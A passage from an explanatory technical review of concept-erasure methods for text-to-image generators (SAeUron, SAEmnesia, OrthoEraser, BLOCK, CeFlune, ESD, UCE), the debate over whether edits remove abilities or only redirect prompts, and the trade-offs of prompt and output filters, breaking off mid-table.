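Here x is a vector of d numbers from the generator's layer, and z holds the activations of n features, where n is usually several times d. The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the network until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. Many versions replace the encoder with

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

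which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The network must then describe each vector with only k features, which encourages it to find features that match recurring content. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by a fixed direction, one column of W_dec, and adds up the results. An editor can therefore change one term of this sum and leave the other terms alone.

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used this method to erase concepts from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model came from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles, whose creators had fine-tuned it to draw all of them. The researchers recorded activity from two cross-attention blocks, one that strongly affects objects and one that strongly affects styles. At each of 50 denoising steps, each block produces a 16 by 16 grid of positions, with 1,280 numbers per position. Each position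 is a separate training example, with no label for what the picture shows.

To find the features for a concept c, the researchers then compare pictures with and without it. At each denoising step, feature i receives the score

score(i) = μᵢ(with c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with c) − μᵢ(without c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without c)

where μᵢ is the feature's average activation in the given set of pictures and the sums run over all features. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The score is the feature's share of all activity when the concept is present, minus its share when the concept is absent.

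The table uses an invented autoencoder with four features to show how this works for blood. The feature labels are also invented. In a real autoencoder, someone has to look at the pictures that activate a feature before naming it.

| Feature | Average with blood | Share | Average without | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red liquid | 6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Human figures | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
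| Dark backgrounds | 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blue sky | 1 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | |

With a cut-off of 0.1, the editor would select only the feature for red liquid. The feature for human figures is twice as active in the bloody pictures, but the autoencoder's total activation also doubles, so the feature's share stays the same and its score is zero. Subtracting the raw averages would have given the two features almost the same score, 5 for human figures and 5.5 for red liquid.

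Cywiński and Deja set the cut-off as a percentile of all the scores. They used the 99.999th percentile for styles and tuned the percentile separately for each object, selecting 1.9 features on average.

While the model generates a picture, the editor's code intercepts the activity that leaves the block, encodes it and changes each selected feature by the rule

new zᵢ = γ · μᵢ(with c) · zᵢ, if zᵢ > μᵢ(all pictures)

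where γ is a negative number. Weaker activations stay as they are, which avoids interfering where the concept is probably absent. The decoder then turns the features back into a vector for the next block, and the code adds back whatever part of the original vector the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.

Suppose that half of the pictures in the example contain blood, so that the red liquid feature has an overall average activation of 3.25. At a position where its activation is 4, a multiplier of γ = −1 gives −1 × 6 × 4 = −24. At a position where its activation is 2, below the average, nothing changes. A large negative value pushes the picture away from blood, whereas setting the feature to zero would only remove its contribution. This push may offset traces of the concept in other features, although strong steering can leave visible artifacts.

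The benchmark's removal rate is the share of pictures for the erased concept in which a classifier no longer finds that concept. Two retention rates, one for styles and one for objects, give the share of pictures in which the classifier still recognizes concepts that were not erased. Cywiński and Deja report that, when erasing styles, SAeUron had a removal rate of 96.8% and retention rates of 98.7% for other styles and 98.1% for objects. It did worse when erasing objects, with a removal rate of 84.2% and retention rates of 90.1% for other objects and 76.8% for styles. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights selected by a gradient-based score, did better on objects, averaging 94.3% across the three measures against SAeUron's 83.7%.

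The selected features seemed to correspond to recognizable content. Butterfly features were active over the butterfly whatever the picture's style, and brick-style features were active over the brick pattern but not the object in front of it. An editor can map where features are active before changing anything, which is hard to do with a fine-tuned model.

Li and colleagues later found much more collateral loss than the original paper, which had reported high retention rates. In their test, SAeUron removed all six target concepts from every picture, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Erasing Van Gogh's style also removed five unrelated objects from every picture. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues used the standard Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts from ChatGPT, while Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders using a model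 and short prompts built around the benchmark's own concepts. When another team reran the public code on that benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, other objects still appeared 85.6% of the time. SAeUron therefore seems precise on its own benchmark, but an editor would need to test it elsewhere before relying on it.

### When one concept splits across several features

Ordinary training allows an autoencoder to spread one concept across several features, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, it may divide flowers among several features, each of which responds to some flowers or to some parts of them. An editor then has to guess how many features to suppress. Suppressing too few leaves part of the concept in place, and suppressing too many can affect neighbouring concepts.

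Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, dealt with this problem by adding labels. They started with an autoencoder that had learned without labels, computed SAeUron's score for each concept and assigned the concept to its highest-scoring feature. Then they continued training with an extra penalty for each concept present in a picture:

Assignment loss = −log σ(v)

Here v is the assigned feature's value before TopK, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. The loss is large when the assigned feature is weak and approaches zero as the feature gets stronger, so training strengthens the link between concept and feature. A second term discourages object features and style features from being active together, and a third keeps most features inactive. The labels take little work to obtain because the prompt that produced each picture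 already names its object and style.

After this training, the highest score of any feature for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and one feature stood out clearly from the rest. Using one feature per concept also reduced the number of combinations to test during tuning from 210 per concept with SAeUron (seven multipliers for each of 30 possible numbers of features) to seven, one for each multiplier.

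On UnlearnCanvas objects, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% across the three measures, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron. The largest gain was in style retention, which rose from 74.1% to 88.5%. SalUn's average was higher than both. When Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects one after another, the removal rate was 92.4% for SAEmnesia and 64% for SAeUron, but even SAEmnesia's average retention rate dropped to 60.9%.

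The team also tested nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts. NudeNet made 9 detections after SAEmnesia and 18 after SAeUron. The only labeled training prompts for nudity were "naked man" and "naked woman", so the editor suppressed two features.

These results are good evidence that one-feature edits can work, but weaker evidence that the generator itself stores a concept in one place. The researchers trained the autoencoder to gather each concept into one feature, but they did not change the generator's weights, so its neurons may still mix concepts.

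The labels also limit the method to concepts that someone has listed. For a new concept, the editor can either retrain the autoencoder or use the existing feature with the highest score. Similar concepts, such as dogs and cats, still interfere with each other because the training separates objects from styles but not one object from another. The main experiments used 70 concepts, and Cassano and colleagues doubt that the approach would scale easily to 20,000 or more. They suggest that beyond some point, retraining the generator on curated data would be more practical.

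### Unsafe features with harmless neighbours

Even a feature that responds only to nudity can be hard to remove without affecting other features. A layer has fewer dimensions than the autoencoder has features, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and subtracting the direction for nudity may also subtract part of the direction for a face or a pose.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, measured this overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They selected features that were active more often and more strongly for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, removed their contribution from the layer's vector and passed the result through the encoder again. Some harmless features changed a good deal, although nobody had touched them. The editor then protects the most affected of these features by changing the direction of the edit:

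d* = (I − QQᵀ) d

h̃ = h − λ d*

The vector d is the combined contribution of the unsafe features, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of the protected features. Multiplying d by I − QQᵀ removes the part of d that lies in that span. The editor then subtracts λ times the remainder, d*, from the layer's vector h. Shi and colleagues set λ to 3 because smaller values left some unsafe content and larger ones began to change the rest of the picture.

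On I2P, the unedited model's pictures produced 646 NudeNet detections. Directly suppressing the unsafe features reduced this to 17, and the projected edit reduced it to five. FID, measured against the unedited model's pictures, was 16.64 with direct suppression and 1.15 with the projected edit. Suppressing random features left 598 detections, so the choice of features mattered. Amplifying the selected features raised the count modestly, to 691, which also supports this conclusion.

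OrthoEraser is also one of the few feature-based methods tested on violence. The share of pictures that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 40.1% to 15.6%. Some of the pictures still flagged may be harmless, since Q16 produces false alarms, but the reduction was still far smaller than for nudity.

### Replacing the layer behind the text encoder

SAeUron and SAEmnesia both intervene mainly inside a U-Net, and collecting their training data requires generating thousands of images. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) found that newer models can be edited with less compute at the small layer that converts the text encoder's output into the form the backbone needs. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity all have this layer, and every prompt passes through it, whether the backbone is a diffusion transformer or an autoregressive model.

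Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The equations are nearly the same:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

ŷ has to match the original layer's output for x, rather than x itself. Each token has 32 active features. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also send a summary of the whole prompt through another small network, which BLOCK also replaces. Training needs only text, because no image has to pass through the backbone. It took about 10 to 100 minutes per model, and erasing a concept afterwards took about a second or less.

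To erase Van Gogh, the editor runs the name through the transcoder and notes which features are active for its tokens. Each of these features is paired with a feature that is active for empty text, and the editor rewrites its column in the decoder:

new wᵢ = (z∅ⱼ / zᵢ) · wⱼ

Here feature j is the partner of feature i, z∅ⱼ is the partner's activation for empty text, and zᵢ is feature i's activation for the name. When the name appears in a prompt, zᵢ cancels out and the decoder adds z∅ⱼwⱼ, as it does for empty text. The backbone therefore receives almost nothing about Van Gogh but still receives the rest of the prompt.

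BLOCK redirects every feature that is active for the name, including any that other words also activate. Unlike SAeUron, it does not check whether a feature is specific to the concept. The resulting damage depends on how well the transcoder has separated the words.

Kumar and colleagues tested mainly UnlearnCanvas's 20 objects and ten distinctive styles. The benchmark's own style classifier recognized at most about 6% of the styles in pictures from these newer models, so they used a vision-language model instead. Its labels matched those of two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures in which both raters saw the intended style. The "before" columns in the table, calculated from its accuracy, show how often it failed to find a requested concept in unedited pictures.

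| Model | Style missing before | Style missing after BLOCK | Object missing before | Object missing after BLOCK | Other objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 69.6% | 5.7% | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| FLUX | 68.2% | 88.6% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 61.2% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 36.8% | 85.4% | 3.6% | 90.2% | 95.7% |

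The results for objects are strong except in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where nearly a third of the pictures still showed the erased object. The results for styles are inflated because the models often failed to produce the style even before editing. On FLUX, LocoEdit and UCE scored 66.5% and 67.4% for style removal, no better than the unedited model.

The same paper compared BLOCK with older methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5. SAeUron removed styles in 66.5% of cases, close to BLOCK's 69.6%, while ConceptPrune removed them in 52.2%. After an object edit, other objects remained recognizable in 90.1% of pictures with SAeUron and 72.3% with ConceptPrune. In this test, editing sparse features (SAeUron) worked clearly better than editing individual weights (ConceptPrune), both for removing styles and for preserving other objects.

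BLOCK can also remove concepts missing from its training data, but less well. A transcoder trained on five of the ten styles removed those five in 71.2% of cases and the other five in 52.6%. The second figure is not far above the unedited model's average of 37.9% across all ten.

Kumar and colleagues tested nudity removal on FLUX with I2P prompts. Detections fell from 605 to 153, slightly fewer than the 173 left by UCE, and FID worsened only from 21.3 to 22.8, compared with 30.7 for UCE. Few I2P prompts contain overtly toxic language, so some of the redirected features probably cover more than the most obvious words for nudity. However, a quarter of the detections remained, and these results don't show whether a user could detach the transcoder.

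### Comparing a concept with empty text

In 2026, Li and colleagues returned to the generator's own parts, but at a coarser scale. Their method, CeFlune, treats each linear module (a weight matrix with its bias) as a single unit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 264 such modules, and each can contain millions of weights. The method borrows from brain imaging, where researchers compare activity during a task with activity at rest. In CeFlune, the task is a prompt such as "church", and rest is an empty prompt.

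The method first reduces the activity entering or leaving a module to one number:

ψ(h) = (share of nonzero entries in h) · Σ |hₙ| / ‖h‖

The ratio on the right is small when a few entries dominate and large when the activity is spread evenly. A module's response at each step is ψ of its output minus ψ of its input, so it measures how much the module spreads or concentrates the activity. Li and colleagues record the response at every denoising step for both prompts and average it over 60 random starts, giving two curves per module.

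A rank correlation test then checks whether the two curves rise and fall together. If they do, the module behaves much the same with or without the concept, and CeFlune does not select it. If the correlation is not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05), CeFlune selects the module. When fewer than two modules qualify, it adds those whose curves move in opposite directions.

This rule could miss a module that responds more strongly to churches at every step, because the order of high and low points in its curve might not change. It could also select a module whose response is mostly noise. Noise did affect the selection when there were few random starts. For parachutes, the set of modules selected from one start overlapped by only 20% on average with the set from all 60, and it took 50 starts to reach 83%.

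CeFlune then trains the selected modules and freezes everything else. An untouched copy of the model supplies two predictions for the same noisy picture, p_c for the concept prompt and p_∅ for the empty one. From these the method constructs a target:

p* = p_c − η (p_c − p_∅)

At η = 1 the target is the empty-prompt prediction. CeFlune sets η to the model's usual guidance scale, which is greater than one, so the target lies beyond that prediction on the side away from the concept. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

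- the angle between the edited model's prediction and p*
- any change in direction among the parts of the prediction perpendicular to the concept's direction, p_c − p_∅, to protect other content
- any tendency of the new prediction to move from p_∅ back towards the concept
- the difference between each selected module's response to the concept and its original response to empty text.

With 600 updates per concept, CeFlune raised the share of images without the target concept from 14.2% to 96.8% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. The average CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 25.75 to 24.57. In Stable Diffusion 3, the share rose from 31.4% to 96.8%, and the CLIP score fell from 25.37 to 24.83. For nudity alone, the share rose from 25% to 94% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 52.5% to 91% in Stable Diffusion 3.

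Editing a small part of a model could still damage it. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune changed only six modules, about 1% of the model's parameters, and no test picture showed a parachute afterwards. But the CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 19.58, by far the largest drop among its six edits to that model. Erasing several concepts together was harder than erasing one. When Li and colleagues erased nudity along with four other concepts, the share of pictures free of nudity fell from 94% to 65%.

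Different concepts also shared some of the selected modules. Across 40 concepts, the sets for some pairs from different categories overlapped by as much as 71%. Li and colleagues therefore retrain the modules instead of deleting them, since the same weights may also help to draw something the editor wants to keep.

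## The case that edits redirect prompts and leave the ability in place

A generator that draws a lake when someone asks for a church may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. Some people think most edits only change how the generator responds to the word, and that its backbone can still draw the concept if something else steers it there.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) made this case early in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested seven erasure methods published in the first nine months of 2023. For each one, they found inputs other than the concept's name that made the model generate erased concepts again, without any change to its weights. They suspected that the edits were a form of "input filtering", which blocks the offending words and some related prompts but leaves the concept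 accessible through other inputs.

Their search might have given the model a new ability instead of finding one it already had. To check this, they ran the same search for concepts that the training data probably lacked, and it worked much worse. The same happened on a small generator of handwritten digits that they had trained without one of the digits. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without using text, but they warn that a careless version of such a test can make even an untrained model reproduce a picture.

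### Guidance, ESD and UCE

Three common methods show what this view criticizes. The run-time guidance of Schramowski and colleagues changes only the sampling process, by subtracting a term for unwanted content inside the usual guidance formula:

Guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) − μ · (ε̂(zₜ, t, u) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅))]

Here u is the text listing the unwanted content, and μ holds one weight for each number in the latent grid. A weight is zero wherever the prompt is not leading towards that content. The method works on any latent diffusion model with classifier-free guidance. Nobody disputes that it leaves the ability in place, and anyone running an open-weight model can delete the extra term.

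ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains a similar subtraction into the weights of the U-Net. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, started from the distribution of pictures they wanted the edited model to produce:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the old model, that the label c fits the picture x. Dividing by it makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x). A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate, up to a scaling factor, how the logarithms of these two probabilities change with x. The formula therefore becomes a target for the noise prediction:

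Target = ε̂_old(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ε̂_old(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂_old(zₜ, t, ∅)]

Loss = E ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c) − Target‖²

A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions in the target. If it predicts 0.5 at some point in the grid for "church" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, then η = 1 gives a target of −0.1. The editor needs only the concept's name and 1,000 training updates. CeFlune's target is the same, except that its η is higher by one for the same strength.

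The ESD-x variant of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, and the ESD-u variant trains the rest of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that cross-attention contributes to a car in the picture only when the prompt contains "car", while self-attention contributes to it either way. They therefore recommended ESD-x for a named artist's style and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

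People who hold the redirection view see the loss as the weak point because it compares predictions only for the prompt c. Nothing in it directly discourages the model from drawing the concept in response to a different input. In practice, however, ESD-u had effects beyond its target word. On the I2P prompts, many of which never mention nudity, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. Some erasures were partial. After an edit against churches, the model sometimes drew a church without its crosses, and the classifier still recognized 54.2% of the pictures as churches, compared with 73.8% before.

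Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Pham and colleagues' results contradicted this within months.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) rewrites only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose each new matrix W to minimize

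Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W′ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W′ cⱼ‖²

W′ is the old matrix. E is the list of concepts to erase, each with a text vector cᵢ and a substitute cᵢ*, and P is a list of concepts to preserve. For an artist's name the substitute is a word such as "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The best W has an exact formula:

W = (Σ_E W′ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W′ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

DiffQuickFix later applied nearly the same formula inside the text encoder, with a general penalty on change in place of the list P. UCE takes less than a minute. When UCE erased ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier's accuracy for the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average. Its accuracy for the other nine stayed about the same, whereas with ESD-u it fell to 63.2%. UCE could erase 100 artists together with little effect on FID, but at 500 artists FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

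UCE is a nearly exact example of redirecting a prompt. After the edit, "Van Gogh" produces roughly the keys and values that "art" used to produce, but the edit doesn't change the layers that turn those signals into brushstrokes. If some other input produced the old keys and values, the Van Gogh style would return. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) similarly describes most erasure methods as training or rewriting the model until its output for the target matches its output for a "guide" concept.

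"Input filtering" is still too simple a description, as a test with the word "cat" shows. *Erasing More Than Intended?* reports how often a classifier recognized the requested animal after an edit targeting that word.

| Prompt | Before | After ESD | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 14% | 47% |
| Kitten | 100% | 29% | 73% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% | 69% |
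| Panther | 84% | 42% | 68% |

The table in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) partly supports the redirection view, because cats still appear more often when the prompt uses another name for them. But a filter on the word "cat" would not have affected panthers, and ESD halved the rate for panthers, so the edit must have changed something that several animals share.

### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

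*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the all-or-nothing question of whether a concept is erased with two conceptual models of what an edit might do, which make different predictions. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the way the prompt guides the generator towards the concept. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the generator towards the concept, but the generator has become unlikely to produce it.

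| | Avoidance | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement images | Varied, much as if the prompt were empty | Similar each time, because the model settles on a likely neighbour of the concept |
| Robustness | Other inputs or visual cues can bring the concept back | The concept resists these attempts |
| Collateral loss | Small | Larger, especially for related concepts |

To look for removal, Lu and colleagues included two methods that attack the likelihood more directly. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then moves the original in the opposite direction:

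W_new = W − α (W_copy − W)

Both can change the whole U-Net, and α sets the strength of the task-vector edit.

The team then gradually strengthened the edits and tracked what the models generated when prompted for the erased concept. They converted 25 images per concept into CLIP vectors, averaged the vectors, and measured how far the average had moved from its pre-edit position. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the images tended to converge on one replacement. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied. This is expected if ESD-x and ESD-u work by avoidance, because strengthening the edit changes little once a prompt has no more influence than an empty one.

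The tracking results are suggestive but not decisive. These methods have no common unit of strength, so the shape of a curve depends partly on how researchers measure strength. Consistent replacements can also result from avoidance, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. UCE can produce them by design because it sends every request for an artist's style to the same substitute.

The results fit the predictions about robustness and collateral loss fairly well. Lu and colleagues recovered concepts more easily from UCE and ESD-x than from gradient ascent or task vectors. In pictures of unrelated concepts, a classifier recognized the requested content 75.0% of the time after UCE and 71.3% after ESD-x, but only 60.4% after task vectors and 52.2% after gradient ascent. Some of the robustness of these last two methods may therefore come from general damage rather than removal of the concept, since a model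 that draws almost everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse.

Some methods fit neither model, and Lu and colleagues say the division is not absolute. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them, resisted optimized prompts well but was more likely to complete an erased concept when given a partly generated picture. The study tested ten objects and three painting styles, but not nudity, violence or faces.

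### Assembling a picture from harmless parts

A church or a painter's style might have its own representation in the network, but an unsafe picture may not need one. A generator that can draw skin, bodies and poses could combine them into a nude, and one that can draw people, red liquid and a raised arm could combine those into an assault. Each part is harmless and appears in many ordinary pictures, so an editor cannot delete the parts without ruining the model. If the unsafe concept is only a combination of these parts, there may be nothing separate to delete.

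Xie and colleagues list harmful combinations of harmless concepts among the practical problems that erasure research has mostly neglected. Research on how generators handle new combinations makes the argument plausible. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes models trained on faces with four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then tested on the other four. Success was associated with a training objective over continuous values, as in diffusion models, and with full information about each factor during training. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) presents evidence that trained diffusion models already encode combinations absent from their training data.

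In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on simple scenes and asked for more objects than any training picture had contained. Only some models could do this. In those models, the prediction for each part of the picture depended on only a few pixels and a few of the conditions in the request, so the model could handle each object more or less separately. Imposing this structure on a model that had failed made it succeed.

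Edits seem to miss prompts that combine the erased concept with other attributes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that edits suppress a concept and its close neighbours, but that the concept returns more often as prompts move further from the original wording, as these combinations do. Even with the two most effective edits, a classifier found what the edit should have removed in about a quarter of the pictures.

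The argument has limits, however, because a model can only assemble parts it has learned. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* treats learning new parts as an open problem. A model can't learn the anatomy that clothing covers from clothed bodies, or what a particular person looks like from general knowledge of faces. Pham and colleagues' control experiments also suggest this limit. Their search for inputs worked less well for concepts missing from the training data, whereas it should have worked about as well if generators could assemble anything from general parts.

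Generators cannot always combine even familiar parts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that success on new combinations depended more on the number of different combinations in the training data than on the number of pictures. This limit may matter less for generators trained on billions of web images, which contain a vast range of combinations. But all these experiments used faces or simple scenes, and none shows a model assembling a convincing nude or wound from harmless parts.

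Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered its training data for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues still found exposed body parts in 417 of its pictures for the I2P prompts, about half as many as for version 1.4. The model may have assembled these pictures from what it learned from other images, or it may have learned from explicit images that the filter missed. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by training models on data whose contents they control.

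Removing a whole component of an unsafe concept from the training data does work. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) cites a generator trained without pictures of people. Its developers could not get it to produce any images of people, harmful or benign. Few users would accept a general-purpose generator with that restriction.

The composition argument is therefore most convincing for violence, where the harm often lies in how ordinary things are arranged, and least convincing for the likeness of a named person, with nudity somewhere in between. A model that assembles nudity from parts must still combine them somewhere, so there may be a useful place to edit even if the model doesn't store the concept separately. Both LoCo's stable locations for nudity and OrthoEraser's features suggest that editors can interfere with how the parts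 are combined.

### Blocking every practical route

Supporters of localization can accept much of this criticism and still defend their edits. A safeguard is meant to prevent unsafe pictures, and an ability that no practical input can reach does no harm. Supporters need to show that an edit blocks every method people might actually use to get such pictures, which is a lower standard than proving that the knowledge is gone.

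Edits can cover more routes to a concept if they don't define it only by its name. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) proposes erasing a varied set of expressions for the concept. Models edited this way kept more of their unrelated abilities than models edited with a single keyword, and adversarial attacks recovered the concept less easily. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* instead defines the target by the activity the concept causes in cross-attention, because paraphrases that never name a concept regularly get past edits like UCE.

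Other ways of producing an erased concept do not require a description of it. *ACE* (2025) gives the example of a model edited with ESD to erase the cartoon character Pikachu. If a user supplies a picture of Pikachu and asks an editing tool to add sunglasses, the model still draws the character, because the request can leave out the name that would trigger the edit. ACE trains the model so that guidance leads away from the character whatever the text says.

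Edits computed by formula have more trouble blocking a concept thoroughly in larger models. The key and value matrices hold 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. Novello and Tonello suspect that UCE spreads many tiny changes across the larger matrices, so they add a penalty that concentrates the edit in fewer weights. When Van Gogh's style was erased from SDXL, a CLIP-based classifier still detected it in 86% of pictures after UCE and 72% after their method. But their method also cut the detection rate for Picasso's style from 100% to 58%, while UCE left it at 98%.

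Whether a route is practical also depends on who has the weights. Pham and colleagues did not let their simulated attacker retrain the model, because they considered retraining on enough example pictures a trivial way to undo an erasure. The operator of a hosted service can prevent this retraining, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

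## The case for curating training data and filtering prompts and outputs

Large providers such as OpenAI rely heavily on curated training data and filters for protection. Neither method requires developers to know which layer represents nudity or whether an edit has removed it. Copies of the weights retain the effects of curation. Developers can improve a filter at any time, but it only protects deployments that keep it running.

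### How filters decide

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe a common design for prompt filters. The operator writes a list of unsafe prompts and converts each one into a vector with a text encoder. When a user sends a new prompt p, the filter converts it too, and blocks it if

S(f(p), f(p*)) > τ for at least one prompt p* on the list

Here f is the text encoder, τ is the threshold, and S is usually the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The filter can thus catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the list, but a prompt whose similarity is just below τ gets through even if the picture will be unsafe. An attacker can also learn from each refusal which side of the threshold a prompt was on. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare a prompt with sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and repair the harmful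 region of the picture instead of refusing to show it.

Other filters are classifiers trained on labeled examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that other companies can use for free. It takes text and images and returns a score and a yes or no for each category, plus an overall verdict. It checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but it checks only text for sexual content involving minors. None of its 13 categories covers the likeness of a real person.

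A newer kind of filter is a language model that reads the written policy and reasons about whether a request breaks it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that, for text, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes more time and computing power.

### What a threshold trades off

Any filter that produces a score needs a cut-off. A stricter cut-off raises recall, the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of blocked items that are unsafe. OpenAI reports its moderation classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. On text, it scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence and 0.822 for graphic violence, so the operator has to accept more misses, more false alarms or both for violence than for sexual content.

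Unsafe requests are rare on most services, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag many safe requests. The table uses invented numbers for a service that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

| Setting | Unsafe requests caught | Unsafe requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

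The stricter setting stops 40 more unsafe requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, roughly a thousand for each extra unsafe request it stops. Even at the looser setting, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on the content, since an operator might accept this to stop sexual pictures of children but not to stop cartoon blood.

Users notice when filters block acceptable images. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who makes fashion pictures complained that the image filter had begun to block entire clothing categories and asked Google to restore the earlier setting. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a nudity filter is most likely to make mistakes on clothing that shows skin.

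### What providers report about their own systems

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks at three points. Classifiers screen the request before it reaches the image generator, a monitoring model then examines all the text and pictures the user supplied, and the same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

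To measure these checks, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and generated images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted the images that the judgments, by consensus, found to break its policy. It then worked out which of those images each check would have stopped. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing.

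| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If these misses had been unrelated, about 20 pictures would have passed both checks. In fact, 27 did, so the two checks share some weaknesses but not many.

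In the table, the checks missed a larger share of unsafe pictures in thinking mode. But OpenAI trained that mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, so it produced far fewer unsafe ones, and the share of all prompts that ended in an unsafe picture was almost the same in both modes. A filter's recall is therefore a poor guide to a whole system's safety unless one also knows how often the generator produces unsafe pictures.

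OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports outcomes for the whole system, again on adversarial prompts. The model has two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and the table gives some of the results for Sunburst.

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Request or picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
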